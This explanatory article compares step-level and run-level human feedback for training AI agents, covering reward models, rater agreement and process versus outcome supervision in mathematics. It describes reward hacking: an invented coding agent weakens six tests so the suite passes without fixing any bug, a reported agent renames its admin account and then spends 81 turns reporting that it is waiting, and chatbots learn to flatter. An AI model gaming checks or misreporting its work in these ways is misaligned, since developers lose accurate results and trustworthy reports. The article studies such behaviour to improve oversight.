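# Step-level and episode-level human feedback on AI agents

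## Agents, runs and the feedback people give on them

Developers of AI systems built on language models rely heavily on human feedback, in which people judge what a system produced and the developers use those judgements to adjust it. With a chatbot, people usually judge a single reply. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so people can judge each step separately (step-level feedback) or the whole sequence (run-level feedback, which many papers call episode-level). The choice affects how readily the judges notice bad behaviour, how much their work costs, and how precisely the training signal is tied to what went right or wrong.

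### Agents, steps and runs

A language model is a program that continues text, using patterns it picked up from a very large body of writing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as such a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests, and keeps track of what has happened so far.

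The model acts by writing tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to do things such as search a folder, edit a file, load a web page or send an email. The harness executes each call and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next call, and the loop continues until the agent reports that the task is finished or runs out of time.

A step is one turn of this loop. It consists of a message or a tool call, along with any reasoning the model shows, up to the next response from the environment. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) similarly ends a step where the agent receives a reward, or a response to which its later behaviour could adapt. A run, also called an episode, a trajectory or a rollout, is the full sequence of steps and responses on one task.

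Wang and colleagues describe a real run by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 agent actions and 22 minutes, and the agent never copied the repository. Wang and colleagues point out that no single step was a familiar kind of model error, and the damage came from the way the steps connected.

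By late 2026 many runs were much longer than that. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. The median successful run took 57 minutes, and 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. Step counts varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved one family of tasks (rebuilding a piece of software from examples of its behaviour) in a median of 37 steps, while MiniMax M3 needed a median of 218 steps for the tasks it solved. One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions in which a user keeps sending requirements and corrections, took more than 1,000 agent steps and 27 user messages.

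Step counts are a poor guide to how hard a task is. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Someone judging the run still has all eighty operations to read.

### From judgements to training

Human judgements usually reach the agent in three stages. First, people produce labels, which can be scores for single pieces of work or choices between two pieces. Choices are popular because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one.

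Training consumes far more outputs than people could ever read, so the developers next train a reward model, a second model that scores new outputs in place of a person. When the labels are choices, the standard approach, which Christiano and colleagues applied to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what a person would choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

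Here $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the scores that the reward model gives to outputs A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. It predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and about 88% of the time if A scores two points higher. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. A process reward model learns to predict the label of each step, while an outcome reward model learns from one label on the final result.

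The last stage is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the agent's parameters so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely. For an agent at step $i$ of a run with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

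where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With run-level feedback every reward except the last is typically zero, and the last one carries the verdict on the whole run. Step-level feedback puts a reward on every step. The value of $\gamma$ is a separate decision. If it is close to 1, an early step gets credit for everything that follows it. If it is 0, only the step's own reward counts, and the agent learns one step at a time.

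A procedure of this kind raises the score by whatever route it finds, and the score never perfectly matches what the developers wanted. Gaming, also known as reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on the measure without doing what the task setter wanted. Flattery in chatbots is a familiar case. Raters tend to like replies that agree with them, so agreement earns reward, and the trained chatbot tells users what they want to hear even when they are wrong.

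According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers mostly deal with gaming by patching, which means that someone notices the bad behaviour and changes the reward to stop encouraging it, so patching can't fix behaviour that nobody notices.

### One run, judged two ways

Suppose (the case is invented) that a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund a kettle and adds that the order has not shipped yet. The shop refunds unshipped orders at once. For anything that has left the warehouse, it wants the goods back first. The agent's run has three steps:

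1. It looks up the order, and the record shows that the kettle shipped yesterday.
2. It tries the courier's tracking page, which returns an error.
3. It issues the refund, with a note that according to the customer the kettle has not shipped.

A step-level rater labels each step separately. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the runs of tool-using agents on a three-valued scale. On that scale, the lookup earns +1, the failed page visit earns 0 because it did no harm and led nowhere, and the refund, which broke the shop's rule, earns −1.

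A run-level rater sees the same run beside a second attempt at the same request. In the second attempt, the agent looks up the order, sees that it has shipped, sends the customer a return label and explains that the refund will follow. The rater reads both and prefers the second, and that preference is the entire label. It reflects whether the agent handled the request properly, which is what the shop cares about, but it doesn't show where the first attempt went wrong. The order lookup was equally sound in both runs, yet the label counts against everything in the first run, including the lookup.

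Agent training uses run-level signals more often than step-level ones. Fan and colleagues describe two prevailing methods, fine-tuning on successful runs and reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome, and both typically provide a signal only for the run as a whole.

### A program with six failing tests

The kettle run has one bad step, and a careful rater who looks at that step will catch it. Gaming can also be spread over many steps. The next example is also invented, but it contains only changes that programmers make for good reasons.

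An online shop has a billing program with a suite of automatic tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result. Six tests are failing, each because of a real bug. The shop's developers ask a coding agent to repair the program, and they measure success by whether the suite still reports failures. The agent takes six steps, one for each test, and gives a reason for each step.

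| Step | What the agent changes | The reason it gives | The bug behind the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks a test of simultaneous payments as flaky, so that the suite ignores its failures | The result depends on timing, and the test sometimes passes | Two payments that arrive together overwrite each other |
| 2 | Loosens the tolerance in a sales-tax test from a tenth of a cent to five cents | Computers round decimal fractions in slightly different ways | The program rounds the tax at the wrong stage |
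| 3 | Regenerates the expected output of an invoice test from what the program prints now | A recent redesign left the stored invoice out of date | Invoices leave out discounts |
| 4 | Replaces the exchange-rate service with a stand-in that always returns the same reply | Tests should not depend on an outside network | The program misreads the real service's replies |
| 5 | Restricts a file-saving test to Windows, although the suite runs on Linux | The two systems treat file names differently | The program loses receipts with accented letters in their names |
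| 6 | Moves a test of the year-end report to a nightly job, outside the suite that the developers check | The test takes four minutes and holds everyone up | The report omits 31 December |

The test suite now runs without failures, but the agent has not changed the program, and the shop still loses payments and prints wrong invoices. A rater who sees only one of the six changes, along with the reason for it, may well approve it, while a rater who sees all six is more likely to notice that the agent repaired nothing.

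This is gaming whether or not the agent planned it. Training that had often rewarded a clean suite could produce the same six steps with no scheme in the agent's written reasoning. If the agent leaves out any one of the changes, a test still fails and the developers do not get the clean report they asked for. Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high return and individually insufficient for it. The shorter name is multi-step gaming.

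### Detection, cost and credit assignment

The choice between step-level and run-level feedback depends on three questions. The first is whether raters notice gaming when it happens. Step-level raters look closely at each action but may never consider the actions together. Run-level raters can see the whole run, but two hundred steps can be too much to take in, and raters may skim them if the final report looks clean.

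The second question is how much work raters have to do. Fan and colleagues collected labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, an average of eight or nine judgements per run, where run-level feedback would have needed one. A run as long as MiniMax M3's median successful run in the October benchmark would need over two hundred. But the number of judgements understates the work of run-level feedback, because a conscientious rater still has to read the whole run, and has to read two to make a comparison.

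Credit assignment, the third question, means working out which steps caused a good or bad result. The cause can come long before the failure becomes visible. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Those figures are rough, because a language model annotated the runs, but they are consistent with the example of the renamed chat account, where the agent went wrong early and spent most of the run waiting. With feedback on only the final result, the training procedure gets a signal that such a run failed, but not that the renaming caused it.

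Detection is also connected to the choice of $\gamma$. Developers can collect a label for every step and still train the agent on the sum of all later rewards, so an early step that looks harmless can be reinforced for what it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues propose training on each step's own reward instead, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Training then gives the agent no incentive to set up a reward several steps ahead. They accept that the agent may also miss good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. The billing program is a difficult case for this proposal because a rater might sincerely approve each of the six changes separately. If approving steps separately misses gaming that appears only when they are combined, does that still matter when the agent also learns one step at a time?

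## What a judgement of a step can mean

A team can report that it collected step-level feedback whether it showed raters a single tool call or gave them a finished run and asked where it went wrong. In the billing program, that difference could determine whether anyone catches the gaming.

The terms "step-level" and "run-level" run together five choices:

1. The unit that receives the judgement. It can be part of a step, a whole step, a segment of several steps, or the run.
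2. The view, which is how much the rater sees: the step alone, the step with the history before it, or the finished run.
3. The standpoint. In foresight, a rater asks whether the step was sensible given what the agent knew at the time. In hindsight, the rater asks what the step led to.
4. The form of the answer, either an absolute label such as "correct" or a choice between two alternatives.
5. The optimisation horizon, which the developers set through $\gamma$ in training and the rater never deals with.

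Most combinations are possible. A rater can read a whole run, label one step of it, and still judge that step in foresight by ignoring what happened afterwards.

### What the rater sees

A rater who sees only the refund step in the kettle run labels it good, because it is tidy and cites a reason the shop accepts. If the rater also has the history, the label for the same step changes to bad, because the order record contradicted that reason.

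The score for a repeated step also depends on the steps before it. Under Fan and colleagues' rules for model judges, a failed page visit scores 0 the first time, as in the kettle run, and typically −1 if the agent repeats it unchanged. The two calls can be identical, so a judge needs the history to tell them apart.

The history also shows what the agent left out. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes two model judges for customer-support agents. The first is given only the goal and the final answer, while the second is given every thought, tool call and result and must identify the first step that went wrong. The possible failures include refunding a customer without first confirming that the customer is eligible. A missing check isn't a step, so the second judge has to blame the step that went ahead without it. The first judge is instructed not to call a run faulty just because it can't verify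 the procedure from the final answer, and it could easily pass a polite reply about a forbidden refund.

At the sixth step of the agent's work on the billing program, a rater who sees the history can tell that the agent has already changed the tests five times and has not changed the program. The rater can object, even though the sixth change is no worse than the first. Raters giving step-level feedback can therefore notice a pattern if they see the history. But the form covers only one step, and the agent gave a good reason for that step.

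Steps can also have labels without anyone having judged each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained two reward models on solutions to grade-school problems, both with a label after each step. The process reward model used labels from people who had read the steps. For the outcome reward model, every step of a solution had the same label, which recorded whether the final answer was right.

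### Foresight and hindsight

Researchers can measure how much a change of standpoint matters by revealing a run bit by bit. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) took 2,849 actions from 167 runs and had model judges score how much each action contributed to progress. The judges first saw only the history up to the action, then also its immediate result, and then a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the rest of the run. In one run the agent had to heat a mug, and one judge recognised how the heating depended on earlier steps only when it had the full run.

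*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) judges steps both before their results are known and after the run is over. One model first estimates whether a step is productive. After the run, another model labels every step as productive or unproductive several times, and the system stores the majority label beside the original estimate. The first model can then consult these records when it judges similar steps.

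Foresight and hindsight are hard to keep apart when judging a step. Fan and colleagues give model judges the complete run and instruct them to judge each step on the information available at that point. In the same prompt, they allow a 0 for an incorrect statement if nothing later relies on it and otherwise require −1, so a judge has to read ahead to apply the rule.

Annotators look for the step that caused a failure in hindsight. For *CodeTracer* (2026), they started from the failing test output and traced it back through the decisions that led to it, until they reached the earliest one that set off the failure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had graduate students mark the root-cause step of failed runs and, separately, the step where the failure first became visible. When a search agent retrieves bad evidence, the rule in *SearchAuditor* (2026) is to blame the search if the query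 itself was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the evidence.

People often disagree about which step caused a run to fail. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science labelled failed runs after a calibration round. Two students who labelled the same run named the same step 40.3% of the time, and steps at most five apart 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. The runs are long, so 40% exact agreement is far better than guessing. But training signals built from different annotators' answers would often reward or punish different parts of the same run.

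Papers usually report agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases where the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each run, and their kappa was 0.91 on customer-service runs. On coding runs it was 0.67, even after 24 of 110 runs were removed because no two annotators had picked the same step.

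### Comparisons and the training horizon

Most step labels are absolute, but comparisons also work for single steps. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, cut recorded runs off just before one of the agent's messages and had five language models each write the next message. No human rated the messages. Instead, a rule scored each one between 0 and 1 by how closely its tool calls matched a known good answer. Pairs with different scores became training examples for a reward model. An earlier version, trained to predict the scores directly, learned their usual distribution but not how to analyse the calls.

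Both messages in such a pair follow the same history, so any difference between them belongs to that one step. When a rater compares two complete runs, the difference could come from any step. A comparison gives only an order, however, so the preferred message in these pairs could be a wrong call that scored higher than a worse one.

The optimisation horizon is chosen after all the labels have been collected. Uesato and colleagues used their process reward model to train a solver that wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there, so each step was its own episode. When they tested the solver, they used the same reward model, and therefore the same human labels, to choose among 96 complete solutions.

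Labels can account for a step's later usefulness even when the horizon is short. Farquhar and colleagues include an estimate of that usefulness in each step's reward. A +1 from Fan and colleagues also includes such an estimate, because they give it only to steps that clearly advance the task.

### Three definitions of a bad step

Uesato and colleagues gave raters a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the first major mistake were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. The label on the fifth step therefore shows whether there was a major mistake anywhere in the first five steps.

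Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Under the instructions in their appendix, a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The main text instead uses neutral for ambiguous steps, which can include subtly misleading ones that the appendix would probably class as negative. Raters knew the final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to push them towards one method. For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step.

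Fan and colleagues give −1 to steps that misread a tool's output, invent evidence, break a policy, repeat a failed action without a new strategy, or introduce errors that send the run in the wrong direction. Under their error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it.

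The definitions lead to different judgements of ordinary agent behaviour. The two mathematical definitions were not written for searches or tool calls, so the table extends them by analogy.

| The step | First major mistake | PRM800K | +1, 0, −1 with propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible search that finds nothing | Correct | Neutral, or positive if ruling something out counts as progress | 0, or +1 if the empty result narrows the question |
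| A redundant call | Correct | Neutral if still reasonable, otherwise negative | 0, or −1 if it repeats a failed action unchanged |
| A repair of an earlier error | Incorrect, like everything after the error | Usually no label, because labelling has stopped | +1 |
| A correct step on a bad plan | Incorrect if the plan already rules out the right answer | No label if the rater rejected the plan, otherwise positive or neutral | −1 while it depends on the error |

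The empty search is why Fan and colleagues wanted a middle label. An agent often doesn't know what its environment contains and has to try things to find out. Even so, in their own analysis of model judges, they list acceptable exploration (0), wasteful repetition (−1) and necessary exhaustive search (+1) as easy to confuse. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) counts a step as an error only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so testing several hypotheses is allowed even if some are false. *CodeTracer* treats redundancy as a separate category, and its annotators mark steps such as rereading a file even in runs that pass every test.

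The definitions differ most in how they treat a mistake that the solver corrects. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, a solver that notices and fixes its mistake gets the same label as one that doesn't. Only the definition by Fan and colleagues rewards the fix. Ignoring the fix does little harm in a short arithmetic problem, but an agent working for an hour will make mistakes, and developers want it to recover from them.

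A correct step on a bad plan is the closest of the four to the billing program. Error propagation could in principle spread a −1 over all six changes, but only after a rater calls some step wrong. If the rater accepts the reason for marking the first test as flaky, and the reason for each later change, there is no error to propagate. The first-error rules also depend on someone recognising a first error.

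Lightman and colleagues ran into an unintentional version of this problem. In an early phase of their project, raters labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps that were each reasonable but made hardly any progress. In the later phase, raters labelled complete solutions written in advance.

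### Labels on a thousand agent runs

*AgentProcessBench*, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, applies the three-valued scale to 200 tasks from four existing test sets. HotpotQA and GAIA test finding information, BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, and $\tau^2$-Bench simulates customer service. Five language models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted every task, producing the 1,000 runs.

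Two annotators labelled each run independently and then resolved their differences by discussion. All annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test. In trial rounds, steps in the more complex environments were hard to label consistently, so the annotators were given the official solutions and labels from three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), with instructions to check each step for themselves.

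The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance, because most steps are plainly right or wrong and few are neutral.

The aids may have raised that agreement, since both annotators saw labels from the same three models. Fan and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much. The final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators were clearly not copying. A separate group also relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model labels, and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the aids mostly made the task easier. The five-point drop is small, but some anchoring would also produce a drop like that, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

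Run-level feedback would give every step in a run the same verdict. The labels show how often that verdict would be wrong:

| Test set | Successful runs | Wrong steps in successful runs | Failed runs | Right steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 161 | 14.0% | 89 | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 83 | 12.4% | 167 | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 102 | 3.8% | 148 | 64.3% |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 126 | 8.0% | 124 | 47.3% |

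In the failed BFCL runs, nearly two thirds of the steps were right. Successful runs contain fewer misjudged steps, though about one step in seven was wrong in the HotpotQA runs that reached the right answer. (Few wrong steps need not mean a capable agent, since a weak model that gives up early has less time to make mistakes.)

Under the propagation rule, one early error turns every step that depends on it into a −1, so the share of right steps in failed runs would be higher if annotators had judged each step on its own merits. Fan and colleagues infer from the high share of wrong steps that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate. Their labels alone can't support that conclusion, because a single early mistake followed by many dependent steps would also produce a high share of wrong steps.

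Fan and colleagues also tested whether the propagation rule makes labels more useful. Model judges scored the steps in eight attempts at each GAIA question, and a selection procedure used those scores and a verdict on the outcome to pick one attempt. Removing the rule lowered the share of correct picks from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as the judge, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. With DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, the share rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would make the changes seven, three and two questions. The rule may well help judges that can follow how one error leads to another, as Fan and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is weak.

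The study by Uesato and colleagues shows that agreement between raters can break down when a solution's final answer is right. On the training data, pairs of raters agreed about the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, after four unreliable raters out of 21 were removed. On solutions with a right final answer, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole reasoning was correct, but kappa was only 0.34, because most of the solutions were sound and raters would have agreed on about 80% of them by chance. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually has a fairly obvious mistake behind it, while an error on the way to a right answer can be subtle. Gaming is more like the second case, because the result looks fine.

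### Labelling parts of a step

A judgement can apply to only part of a step. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 485 tasks that require several tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter, with 1,731 step-level labels. Each step has a thought (the agent's reason), an action (the tool it chooses) and an action input (what it sends to the tool). In the kettle run, the thought that the order had not shipped would be wrong, the choice of the refund tool would follow from it, and the order number in the input would be right.

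Annotators marked each of the three parts as correct or incorrect during the run. They rewrote any incorrect part, and the agent continued from the corrected version. They also checked the agent's overall plan before it started. The next step did not exist yet, so they had to judge each part without seeing what followed from it. The method also avoids the problem of how to judge a correct step in a bad plan, because the annotator has already corrected the plan. But it gives no evidence of how the agent behaves after its own mistakes, including whether it would have noticed them.

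Nath and colleagues then compared process and outcome supervision. They generated new training data with GPT-4o in place of the human annotators, and trained reward models to pick the best of 30 attempts at each ToolComp task. When the attempts came from a basic Llama-3.1-8B model, the process reward model picked a correct one 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model 23.89%. When they came from a fine-tuned version, the process reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model.

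Nath and colleagues also varied what the process reward model learned from. The 60.25% came from one label per complete step, with the tool's response included. Without the response, the figure fell to 55.43%. Separate labels for thought, action and input gave lower figures, 49.48% with the response and 45.70% without it. They suspect that labels on the parts are too noisy or too restrictive to learn from.

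The lead also depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns step scores into one score for the run. Taking the highest step score in each run worked best, at 60.25%. Using the average, the minimum or the product of the step scores gave between 23% and 26%, about half of what the outcome reward model achieved. Nath and colleagues explain that the minimum and the average penalise runs that recover from an error, while the product favours short runs. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the run, where it is a good sign of whether the agent succeeded. The winning process reward model was therefore doing something close to judging the outcome, so its lead is weaker evidence for judging every step than it first appears.

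## What step labels achieved in mathematics

Most of the evidence for step-level feedback comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check every line of the working. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process (step-level) and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, and found that the two led to about as many wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels, and found a clear advantage for step labels.

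### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They tracked final-answer error, the share of test problems a system gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step. To estimate reasoning error, they had raters check 200 correct-answer solutions from each system. A program that checks only answers would miss all of these reasoning errors.

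The simplest comparison used no reward model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them, for up to five rounds. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written, so nobody judged individual steps in this part of the study. Each system then answered the test problems by majority vote among 96 attempts. Final-answer error was 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision, but reasoning error was 19.8% with outcome supervision and 11.4% with process supervision.

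| How the solver learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Training on its own right-answer solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
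| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model, without human solutions | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

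The reasoning error rates are averages over two raters who often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters reported lowers the rates from 19.8% and 11.4% to 7.9% and 4.8%. Counting every error that at least one rater reported raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%. The system that learned from answers has the higher error rate each time, by a similar ratio, so the direction of the result seems reliable even though its size is uncertain.

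One solution printed by Uesato and colleagues shows how a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly works out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, multiplies 6 by 2, and gives the right answer, 12. Training on final answers does not discourage such errors. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was especially bad. They also printed five randomly chosen reasoning errors, including a solution that a rater had rejected because of a blank line and that they would have accepted.

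Reward models greatly reduced reasoning error, whether they were trained on step labels or outcome labels. For the solver that imitated human solutions, reasoning error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when an outcome reward model chose the solution. This is surprising because the outcome model had not been trained on step labels, and reasoning error is measured only on solutions with correct answers.

Uesato and colleagues compared the outcome model's predictions with both kinds of label. After every step, the model predicted whether the solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of that gap could be an artefact. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, the first four steps count as correct under the step labels and as failures under the outcome labels, and the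 failure can't be predicted from those four steps. But the result was similar when they compared only the last steps, where this problem disappears. Their explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so an outcome model ends up checking steps.

The study is weaker evidence about human step labels than about supervision in general. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the process reward model from the parameters of the outcome reward model. The two models were never independent, so their similar performance isn't surprising. The lowest reasoning error rates, 3.4% to 3.8%, are also too close to rank. In a sample of 200, 3.4% is about seven solutions, and the two raters never both faulted the same solution from the system with that rate. When each solver wrote a single solution with no selection, 31.2%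 of answers were wrong after training against the outcome reward model and 34.4% after training against the process reward model.

### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used the original GPT-4 model and MATH, a set of much harder problems. A fixed solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, tests whether a reward model can recognise a good solution. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

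The process reward model estimates a probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

A single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.13. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the minimum instead of the product, and counting neutral steps as bad. The share of problems solved was between 77.4% and 78.2% for all four combinations.

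The large-scale comparison was not a fair test of the labels, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the process model had. The process model's data, PRM800K, consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers, because Lightman and colleagues chose to send those to raters. Only 14.2% of its solutions reached the right answer, so an outcome model trained on PRM800K alone would have seen few correct solutions. Automatic answer checking also gives a good label to any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which may have hurt the outcome model.

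To remove these differences, they ran a smaller experiment with models that had used roughly 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Human labels for it would have cost too much, so the large process reward model took the place of the raters. All the small reward models learned from the same solutions, between 1 and 200 for each problem, and only the form of the label differed:

- a label on each step up to the first error, from the large process model
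- one label for the whole solution, which was good only if the large model accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, from an automatic check of the answer.

Reward models trained on step labels were the best at choosing among 500 solutions at every amount of data. Models trained on the large model's whole-solution labels came second, ahead of those trained on the answer check, which fits the suspicion that right answers with bad reasoning were misleading the outcome model. The result is strong evidence that step labels carry more usable information than a single verdict from the same judge. It doesn't show how the two would compare with tired or inconsistent human raters, since one model supplied all the step labels.

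This experiment also suggests that the 2022 and 2023 results differ because of the number of step labels. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the two kinds of supervision performed about equally, as they had on GSM8K, but step labels did better as the data grew. Lightman and colleagues had about 800,000 step labels, while Uesato and colleagues had 9,856.

The advantage survived on exam questions published after the models' pretraining data had been collected:

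| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model did worse than a majority vote in all three AP subjects, and its small overall lead over the vote comes entirely from the contests. The process model scored highest in every category, but the samples are small. Its lead of almost 18 points over the outcome model in calculus amounts to eight questions.

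On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome model performed slightly worse as the number of candidate solutions rose. With more candidates, it was more likely to give a wrong solution the highest score and so select it. The process model did not show this decline on the same candidates. This is a mild form of gaming, because choosing the highest-scoring solution can exploit the reward model's mistakes even when the solver was not trained to do so.

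The process model also accepted some wrong steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solver counted five ways to swap the same colour, one per colour, out of thirty possible outcomes. The process model accepted this plausible step, but there are ten ways, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice moved.

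Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with any of these reward models, which they say was deliberate. They still describe process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method also performed better, whereas safer methods often reduce performance. They base the performance claim on their experiments, but the safety claim on an argument that rewarding steps people endorse will produce reasoning people endorse. They trained no solver that could have tested that argument.

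### Replacing the human raters

Human step labels are expensive, so most work after 2023 has tried to get step labels without human annotators. In a common method, the model writes many continuations from a given step, and the step counts as good if any of them reaches the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which labelled steps by their potential to lead to the right answer, as an early example.

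A step can have the potential to lead to the right answer without being correct. The sampling rule would count the sentence about going out six face masks a day as good, because the model went on to reach 12. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this objection and credits it to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen team still built process reward models, but combined sampled labels with judgements from a stronger language model.

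ProcessBench measures how well a reward model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its score, $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error, $a$, with accuracy on solutions that don't, $b$, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. Fan, Cong and colleagues report that a model trained on labels from sampled continuations (RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B) scored 26.6 out of 100, while a model trained on the human labels of PRM800K (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K) scored 56.5. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the combined labels scored 78.3.

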